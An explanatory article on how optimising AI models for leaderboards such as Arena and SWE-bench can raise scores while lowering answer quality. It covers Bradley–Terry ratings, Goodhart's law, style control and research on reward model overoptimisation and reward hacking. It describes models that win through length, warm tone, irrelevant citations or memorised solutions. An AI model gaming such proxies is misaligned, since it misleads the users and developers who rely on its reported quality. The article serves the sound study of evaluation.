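# How optimising for AI leaderboards can raise a model's rank and lower its quality

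## How a leaderboard turns judgments into a rank

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on a shared test or by votes on their answers. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). Companies quote their leaderboard positions when they release a model, journalists report them, and buyers use them to choose among more models than anyone could try. Developers also use the scores to decide which version of a model to release. Choosing versions by their scores may give a company a better model, but it may also give it one that is only better at scoring, and sometimes one whose answers careful readers reject.

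### What the scores measure

Every leaderboard relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people care about. Leaderboards differ mainly in who or what judges the models.

Many leaderboards set fixed questions with known answers and report the share that a model gets right. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, is typical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, describe it as 2,294 problems from real issue reports in open-source software. Each project's own test suite decides whether the model's repair works, and the score counts the repairs that pass. The score is used to measure a wider ability to do a software engineer's work, but faulty tests can make it too low and memorised solutions can make it too high. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit that OpenAI published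 in February 2026, which found evidence of both. It covered 138 problems, from a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

Most requests to chatbots have no answer key, so some benchmarks use a judge model, an AI model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. ArenaHard takes difficult prompts from Arena, a crowd-voting leaderboard, and has a judge model compare each answer with a baseline model's. The resulting win rate is a proxy for people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for quality, and either proxy can fail. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena in *The Leaderboard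 Illusion*. This high correlation may not hold for models that companies have since tuned to score well with the judge. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which judge models gave better marks to longer answers, and to answers with citations and formatting, whether or not the content was right.

Arena itself asks people to make the comparison. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and moved to its own website in 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. In the post announcing the latest name, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month.

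Chatbot Arena rose in large part because the alternatives were weak. Singh and colleagues explain that academic multiple-choice tests had stopped reflecting the open-ended ways people were using the models. A site where anyone can ask anything receives new questions every day, so in principle it can keep up with the models and pick up uses that no test designer foresaw. By 2024 the founders had collected over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. In their slides of that year, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure. Satisfaction is a proxy for quality, probably a good one where a reader can tell a good answer on sight, as with the tone of a birthday message, and a poorer one where the answer needs checking, as with the dose of a medicine.

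### From one vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena might ask for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers without names. The visitor picks the better letter or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals which models wrote the letters only after this vote. Votes cast after the reveal do not count, which keeps a visitor's opinion of a company out of the result. If the visitor continues the chat, Arena draws a new pair of models. Some models appear under code names because their makers have not released them yet.

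The basic ranking uses only the identities of the two models and the outcome. It leaves out the visitor's reasons and whether the visitor checked that the letter stated the law correctly.

The simplest way to rank models would be by the share of votes that each one wins, but this would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns paired wins and losses into one strength number per competitor. (The first version of the site used Elo ratings, the related system from chess.) The Arena score is that number on a conventional scale. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

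P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or about 64%. A lead of 20 points gives an exponent of −0.05 and a win rate of about 53%, so the lower-rated model would still win about 47 votes out of 100.

Arena runs the calculation backwards to get ratings from votes. If A and B had only met each other, and A had won 64 of 100 contests, the gap would be 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer has to find all the ratings together. It tries a set of ratings and gives each vote a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of that vote's outcome under those ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* sets out this loss function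 along with more elaborate versions of the statistical model. If A is 100 points ahead, a vote for A adds about 0.45 to the total penalty and a vote for B adds about 1.02. The ratings with the smallest total penalty become the leaderboard. A vote for the boiler letter therefore joins all the other votes in the next calculation, which slightly shifts the two models' ratings and, through their other opponents, every other model's, rather than adding a set number of points to the winner.

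The reliability of the order depends on the number of votes. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that September, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. By a rough calculation from the formula above, 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents with exactly known ratings give a 95% confidence interval of about 22 points on either side. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind the rankings, includes a sample top ten from votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1124 and the tenth model had 1061, so voters should have preferred the leader over the tenth about 59% of the time. The ranks alone don't show that the second and third models were less than 5 points apart, with intervals (1082 to 1114 and 1078 to 1108) that overlapped almost entirely.

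### What the rating takes for granted

Singh and colleagues list the conditions under which Bradley–Terry ratings are reliable. The comparisons must form a connected network, so that a chain of contests links any two models. Bradley–Terry also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula puts A's win rate over C at 76%, whether or not voters ever compared the two. No set of single scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which might happen if, for example, each model were strong on a different kind of prompt.

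Finally, the results must come from unbiased sampling, so that they represent how each model performs. Arena does not pair models evenly. Its 2025 policy gives a public model more contests if its score is high or still uncertain, and LMArena states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever probabilities it sets. Reweighting addresses the uneven pairing, but it does not help when a company has measured several versions of a model and published only the luckiest, because the company picks that version after the scores are calculated.

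Even if all of these conditions held, the rating would be an accurate summary of votes, but the formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Arena can add terms for length and formatting (an adjustment known as style control), but the adjusted rating is still calculated from votes.

### Goodhart's law

Worry about using scores as targets is older than AI. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each targeted the monetary aggregate (a way of counting money) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates the banks had targeted. This led the British economist Charles Goodhart to remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", according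 to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's unattributed repost of his first-person account.

Goodhart did not offer his remark as a theory. The account describes it as humorous and based on limited observation, and Radix UK's *Big data* later quoted him calling it a throwaway line. Some firmer support soon came from Andersen (1985), who studied a range of developed economies. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports that in this work the aggregate each country targeted related to the wider economy differently from the aggregates it did not target.

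The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), whose *'Improving ratings'* was about the audit of British universities and drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives her sentence as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader than Goodhart's remark and more absolute, since he described only a tendency to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, complain that wide use may have made the term ambiguous, and they distinguish the ways a proxy can fail.

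They also note that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made this point first. He presented an earlier version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in May 1974. He argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores stopped being evidence of learning, and the children spent lesson time on test answers instead of the skills the programme was meant to teach.

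For leaderboards, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to give better answers. Companies put pressure on it whenever they choose or train a model for its score. We cannot tell from the classic statements how much pressure it can withstand, and a rising score may well reflect real improvement. Finding out whether it does requires evidence of quality that does not come from the score.

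### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and worse models

True quality here means how well an answer serves its purpose, as judged by a competent person with time to check it. That person might be a housing lawyer for the letter about the boiler, or a professional translator for a translation. Judges with different purposes can disagree, so anyone claiming that quality has fallen has to specify the judge and the purpose.

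Critics of leaderboards often treat three complaints as one, though each needs different evidence. A score is inflated if it is higher than the same model would get from a fair measurement. A ranking is wrong if it places a model above a better one. A model is worse if its answers have lower true quality than those of the version the company would otherwise have released.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the first two faults can occur without any change in the model. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. By the formula, a 17-point gap would mean that the higher-scoring copy beats the other about 52% of the time. The margins of error were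 about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is to be expected from chance. But a company that published only the higher figure would, on average, be publishing an inflated score. Four other models scored between the two copies, so each ranked above one copy and below the other, and at least one of those two placements must have been wrong.

Inflating scores does not necessarily change the ranking. If the questions of a fixed test leaked and every model gained five percentage points, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. On Arena, a uniform gain would not show, because only the gaps between ratings have meaning. A ranking can also be wrong because a rival's score is too low.

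Optimising for a leaderboard can also produce a worse model, even when the leaderboard measures voters' preferences accurately. Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that wins more votes. That version wins because its answers are warmer and longer, although they contain more mistakes. Its score is not inflated, since voters really do prefer it, and more votes would only confirm the result. To detect the loss in quality, somebody has to give both versions' answers to people who will check them.

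## How raising a score can lower quality

A company that releases the chatbot with more votes and more mistakes ends up with a worse product because it relied too heavily on votes as a proxy for quality. A proxy can also mislead without harming the product. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that make a proxy diverge from the goal it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

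### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect measurement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height is only loosely related to ability, so the tallest candidates tend to play less well than their height suggests. Similarly, the top model on a leaderboard is usually strong but has also had some luck with its votes.

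Extremal failure occurs when someone pushes a proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Among chatbots' ordinary answers, longer ones may well be more complete. But training for length produces answers longer than any in the original sample, and at that length extra words may add nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a case from practice in which optimised models wrote very long answers even where a short one would have been better.

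In the causal case, someone raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who alters test marks, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the marks useless as a measure of learning. Similarly, some models could reproduce SWE-bench repairs from memory, and a memorised repair passes the project's tests without any gain in programming ability.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, that the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Buyers use a leaderboard to find the best model, while each company wants to sell its own. Once a company knows that buyers rely on the Arena score, it can train its chatbot to suit the voters. This exploits one of the other three mechanisms, so a misleading rank may have several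 causes.

### A lead that is partly luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

score = quality + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of quality, and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score one should expect to be real. With noise that averages zero, it becomes:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

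Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction at the end is one half. If the models average 1000 and one scores 1060, its expected quality is 1030, and the other 30 points of its lead are probably luck. A model that scores 1040 has an expected quality of 1020. Both scores are probably too high, but the model with the higher score is still more likely to be better.

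When a company picks a version by such a score, half of the apparent gain will be noise. The chosen version will still be better, on average, than one picked at random. So noise alone inflates the winner's score without making the model worse.

The more similar the candidates are, the more of a lead is due to luck. An Arena score based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. In a wide field where true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, about 1% of a lead would be luck. Among near-identical versions of one model, where that standard deviation might be only 11, luck would account for half.

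Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid the regressional effect. According to *Embedded Agency*, it also seems to be the easiest of the four effects to correct for, because anyone who knows the variances can shrink each score towards the average by the right fraction. If every score is equally noisy, this doesn't change the ranking.

Under these assumptions, expected quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another mechanism caused the fall.

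### When appeal displaces quality

Now replace the noise with surface appeal, meaning anything that wins points without making the answer better for its purpose:

score = quality + surface appeal

A company has three versions of a chatbot to choose from. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Quality | Surface appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| C | 55 | 40 | 95 |

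If it goes by the score, the company releases C, the worst of the three. Luck has nothing to do with it.

C wins despite having the lowest quality because appeal is easier to gain than quality, and gaining it reduces quality. Moving from A to B loses 5 points of quality and gains 15 of appeal. Moving from B to C loses another 10 and again gains 15. Both conditions are necessary for a lower-quality version to win. If the company could raise appeal without reducing quality, it could have a version with 70 points of quality and 40 of appeal, which would win with a score of 110 and do no harm beyond the inflated score. If giving up 15 points of quality added only 10 of appeal, the new version would score 75 and lose to A.

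Raising a model's score might conflict with improving its quality. In a letter about a broken boiler, admitting doubt about the landlord's legal duties may make the answer more accurate but less impressive. A company's training budget is also limited, so spending more on making answers appealing leaves less for making them accurate.

A partial correction may not be enough. If the leaderboard could remove half of the appeal from each score, A would have 75, B 77.5 and C 75. The company would release B, which is better than C but worse than A. A would come first only with a stronger correction. Removing three-quarters of the appeal, for example, would give A 72.5, B 71.25 and C 65.

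Suppose the company had started from an earlier version with a quality of 55 and an appeal of 5. The score would have risen from 60 to 80 at A, 90 at B and 95 at C, while quality rose from 55 to 70 at A, then fell to 65 at B and 55 at C. The first step fixed faults that any reader would notice, which raised both the score and quality. After that, increasing appeal was an easier way to gain points than improving quality. Someone who watched only the score would have missed the decline, because the score rose at every step. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it reduce true quality, and here it begins after A.

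### The first curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, hired people to compare pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model on the choices. A reward model is an AI model that scores answers to predict which one people will prefer. The researchers trained theirs with the same kind of penalty that Arena uses for its ratings, but it scores individual texts, including ones that nobody has compared.

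The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. A moderate amount of this training worked very well. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won 61% of comparisons against summaries by the people who wrote the posts, while a conventionally trained model ten times its size won 43%.

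Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models against an earlier version of their reward model, optimising each more than the last. Hired labellers judged the summaries on how well they conveyed a post to someone who could not read it. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. According to the labellers, light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

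The same happened with ROUGE, an older and cruder automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. For each post, the researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries and picked the one with the best ROUGE score. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than when the researchers picked summaries using a reward model. ROUGE was also less accurate on better models, even when nobody had optimised for it. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the conventionally trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the improved ones. A leaderboard that separates weak models well may therefore be of little use to buyers comparing strong ones.

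Labellers are too expensive for anyone to plot many such curves. Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They defined true quality as the gold model's score, so measuring it took only computing time.

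Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. They wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives 5.9, so d is about 2.4, while 60,000 answers give 10.0 and a d of about 3.2.

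The average gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the loss that offsets it as d grows, and each method has its own values of both. The first curve has slope α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than the original model's. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which would take about 1,400 answers per question. By the same method, the second curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, and its gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

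Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they had any results for larger n. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

Better proxies delayed the fall in quality. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, and more labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started at a higher quality and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In their set-up, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

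One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though few people would consider it the better answer. The gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

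*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the fall in quality to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The researchers expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They advise caution in applying the curves to more capable systems, and this advice matters more now than it did in 2022.

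A company that compares finished versions on a leaderboard and releases the highest scorer is also doing best-of-n selection, but with a small n. On the scale Gao and colleagues used, choosing among 30 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 2.4, less than half the figure for 1,000. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can produce a much larger divergence. So if quality collapses while the score rises, training is a more likely cause than the final choice between versions, unless the versions were already very different.

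### How well the curves have held up

Overoptimisation also occurs when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits this kind of training too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Quality here was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. A penalty on length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but it did not cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

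*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It overstates the evidence when it says that the curves from Gao and colleagues prove Goodhart's law. The curves compare only one kind of proxy with one kind of gold standard, and regressional noise alone would not have made the gold-standard score fall.

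The survey also reports that developers can slow overoptimisation by retraining the reward model on fresh human choices, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues had already worked out a possible explanation. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, the final quality is βd log k higher than with a single round. Two rounds therefore add 0.69βd, and gaining the same amount again takes four rounds in total. The formula must break down once the rounds become very short.

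Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise, given the amount of human feedback behind the proxy. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the method, the expected gain in quality cannot exceed

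σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The min takes the smaller of the two quantities, so either can limit the ceiling. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer has no information about the rest. The gain from picking the best known answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of known answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further from its starting point cannot raise the ceiling. Ignoring p and the constants, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by only about 40%.

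To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design of the 2022 experiments on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and training prompts from Arena. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, had each one pick from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two curves fit better, but for the larger proxies the predicted curve fit significantly better. The fits were slightly looser with realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels.

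This is good evidence that the gains level off, and that collecting more votes postpones the limit only slowly. It does not explain why quality should fall afterwards, because the formula gives only an upper limit, which does not decline. Aouad and colleagues also did not use human raters or train a language model against the proxies. They only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written. The evidence that quality falls when humans are the judges still comes mainly from older experiments, such as the one with Reddit summaries.

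### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Every proxy contains some error, yet training against proxies has often produced better models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines which errors cause harm. It treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error and studies what happens as optimisation increases without limit.

The effect depends largely on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising the proxy is harmless in the long run. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality then rises without limit as a developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no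 upper bound.

With heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, a model can reach a very high average score without getting any better. Suppose a fault in the proxy gives a certain kind of nonsense a score of 1,000,000. A model that produces this nonsense once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10. A KL penalty will not prevent this if the original model also occasionally produced such nonsense, because the change in behaviour is very small.

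Selecting the top scorers has the same problem. If errors have a much heavier tail than quality, an extremely high score most likely comes from one huge error, so the average quality of the top scorers approaches the average of the whole field. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution, and have a heavier tail than quality, higher scores among the top scorers even tend to go with lower quality.

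Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. Scores on text from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. One model's scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would let a model gain much reward without considerably changing its behaviour. This suggests that the reward models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and reward models at other companies may differ.

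If the errors are light-tailed, the fall that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality, because answers that the proxy greatly overrates may have features that make them bad. Versions A, B and C have errors of this kind, since the most overrated version is also the worst.

A score that is right on average at every level of quality can still fail if the size of its errors depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution. Scores for answers of average quality have large random errors, while scores for very good and very bad answers are accurate. The highest scores then go to average answers whose errors happen to raise their scores a lot, so a developer who keeps pushing the score upwards ends up with average quality.

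On Arena, each vote counts as one win, however badly the visitor misjudged the answer, so a single answer cannot put a model at the top. Rare but extreme errors in judgement (heavy tails) are therefore less of a worry there than errors that depend on the quality of the answer. For example, if models win votes by being warmer at the expense of accuracy, Arena will overrate the least accurate models the most.

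## What crowd voters reward, and what careful raters say of the winners

Whether Arena overrates warm but inaccurate models depends on what visitors notice before they vote. They can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and friendly, but to catch a wrong date or a misquoted law they may have to look it up, and Arena doesn't require or pay them to do so. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, Berkeley graduate students took three to five minutes per comparison to check Arena answers against outside sources.

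Judging content has also become harder as the models have improved. The mistakes of an older model such as GPT-3.5 were obvious to most people. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and getting two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points. He could not tell which was better. A voter who can't separate two answers on content may declare a tie or choose by length and tone.

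In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested how much errors affect ratings by giving deliberately flawed answers to raters, including crowd workers, experts and AI models. They rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, published *Does style matter?*, which presents a way to separate style from content. It starts with the questions of why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

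The method adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. If β is a model's strength, and the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, the formula with natural logarithms becomes

log(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary formula. The four z terms compare the two answers on length, headings, bold text and lists. Length is the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For each vote, the length term is

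z₁ = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes a given gap count for more between short answers. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

LMSYS fits β and γ to the votes together, using the same method as for ordinary ratings. Each γ estimates how much a feature helps an answer win. The β values, which no longer include that effect, give the style-controlled ranking.

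LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling is by standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length gains 0.249 in log-odds, so it would win about 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, or twice the margin of error of a score based on 1,000 votes.

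Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of the regression. The estimate for lists was then 0.111, more than three times as high as with length included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was attributable to length.

The correction moved some models a long way. Models can share a rank, and each cell gives the rank before and after.

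| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models owed much of their position to style, but ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first when style was corrected for. Length and formatting also affected models differently. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th, while correcting for length alone moved it only to 14th, although length had a much larger effect on votes in general.

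Arena still maintains a style-controlled ranking for text. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the public dataset, and Arena updated the data by hand.

### Tone and citations

In April 2025 LMArena added emojis and tone to the regression and called the result sentiment control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena used an AI model to sort the chatbots' replies into five tones. The estimated effects were 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, all much smaller than the 0.238 for length in the same regression. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own (−0.004). Critics who say voters reward emojis may be seeing a preference for the cheerful answers in which emojis tend to appear.

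Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that the preference for very negative answers comes from visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back.

The raw win rates don't account for whether the answers were correct. LMArena's example of a negative reply wrongly states that a girl has seven sisters when she has one, so a voter could have rejected it for the error alone. Correcting for style and sentiment together lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers were long and full of emojis, and raised Claude 3.7.

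The appeal of citations is more troubling, because readers treat them as a sign that a claim has support. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a section of Arena for chatbots that search the web. They found that answers with more citations tended to win.

To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers had an AI model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, compare each claim with the web page cited for it, and label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. They then added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry regression. Irrelevant citations had almost the same estimated effect (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), and contradicting citations had no significant effect.

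An irrelevant citation does not make a claim false, and Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so answers with many links may have been preferred for other merits. But a company that tuned a chatbot on these votes would have little reason to make it cite pages that support its claims rather than pages that are merely on the same topic.

Voters adjusted to the task in one respect, favouring length less when they wanted to look up a fact. Its estimated effect was 0.156 on those prompts, compared with 0.334 across all prompts.

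### Surge AI's 500 votes

These regressions measure what wins votes, but not how often the worse answer wins. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

It published two of the votes as examples, and in both the winning answer made a mistake that a minute's checking would have caught. In one, the winner placed a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winner claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against about 64).

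The examples are convincing, but the percentage is hard to interpret, mainly because of ties. Arena visitors can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). If Surge looked only at votes with a winner and always chose a winner itself, a coin toss would disagree with Surge 50% of the time. The margin of error for 500 votes is about 4 points, so 52% would mean that Arena's voters did no better than a coin toss.

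If ties count as verdicts, chance produces more disagreement. For example, if the voters and Surge's reviewers each called 30% of the contests a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B, unrelated verdicts would differ about two-thirds of the time. With 52% disagreement, the two groups would then have agreed more often than by chance.

Other data suggest how much disagreement is normal. *VisionArena* (2024) studied a version of Arena for questions about images, and had three experts judge 100 contests that users had already voted on. Users disagreed with experts in 28% of cases when ties were excluded and 44% when they were included. Experts disagreed among themselves in 23% and 41% of cases. Surge's 52% is somewhat worse than these figures if it counted ties, and far worse than any of the academic comparisons if it left them out.

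Surge's post does not give the rule for ties or explain how the company picked the votes, who reviewed them, or how often the reviewers agreed. It also gives no timings to support its claim that visitors skim for two seconds before voting. Surge would gain customers if AI companies came to distrust free votes. The cake pan example stands despite these problems, but nobody outside the company can check the 52% figure.

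### Crowd and expert verdicts

Chiang and colleagues documented their test better, but its comparisons were easier to judge. They sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two much weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The Berkeley students who served as experts judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and checked the facts with search engines. The crowd agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the expert and the opponent, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

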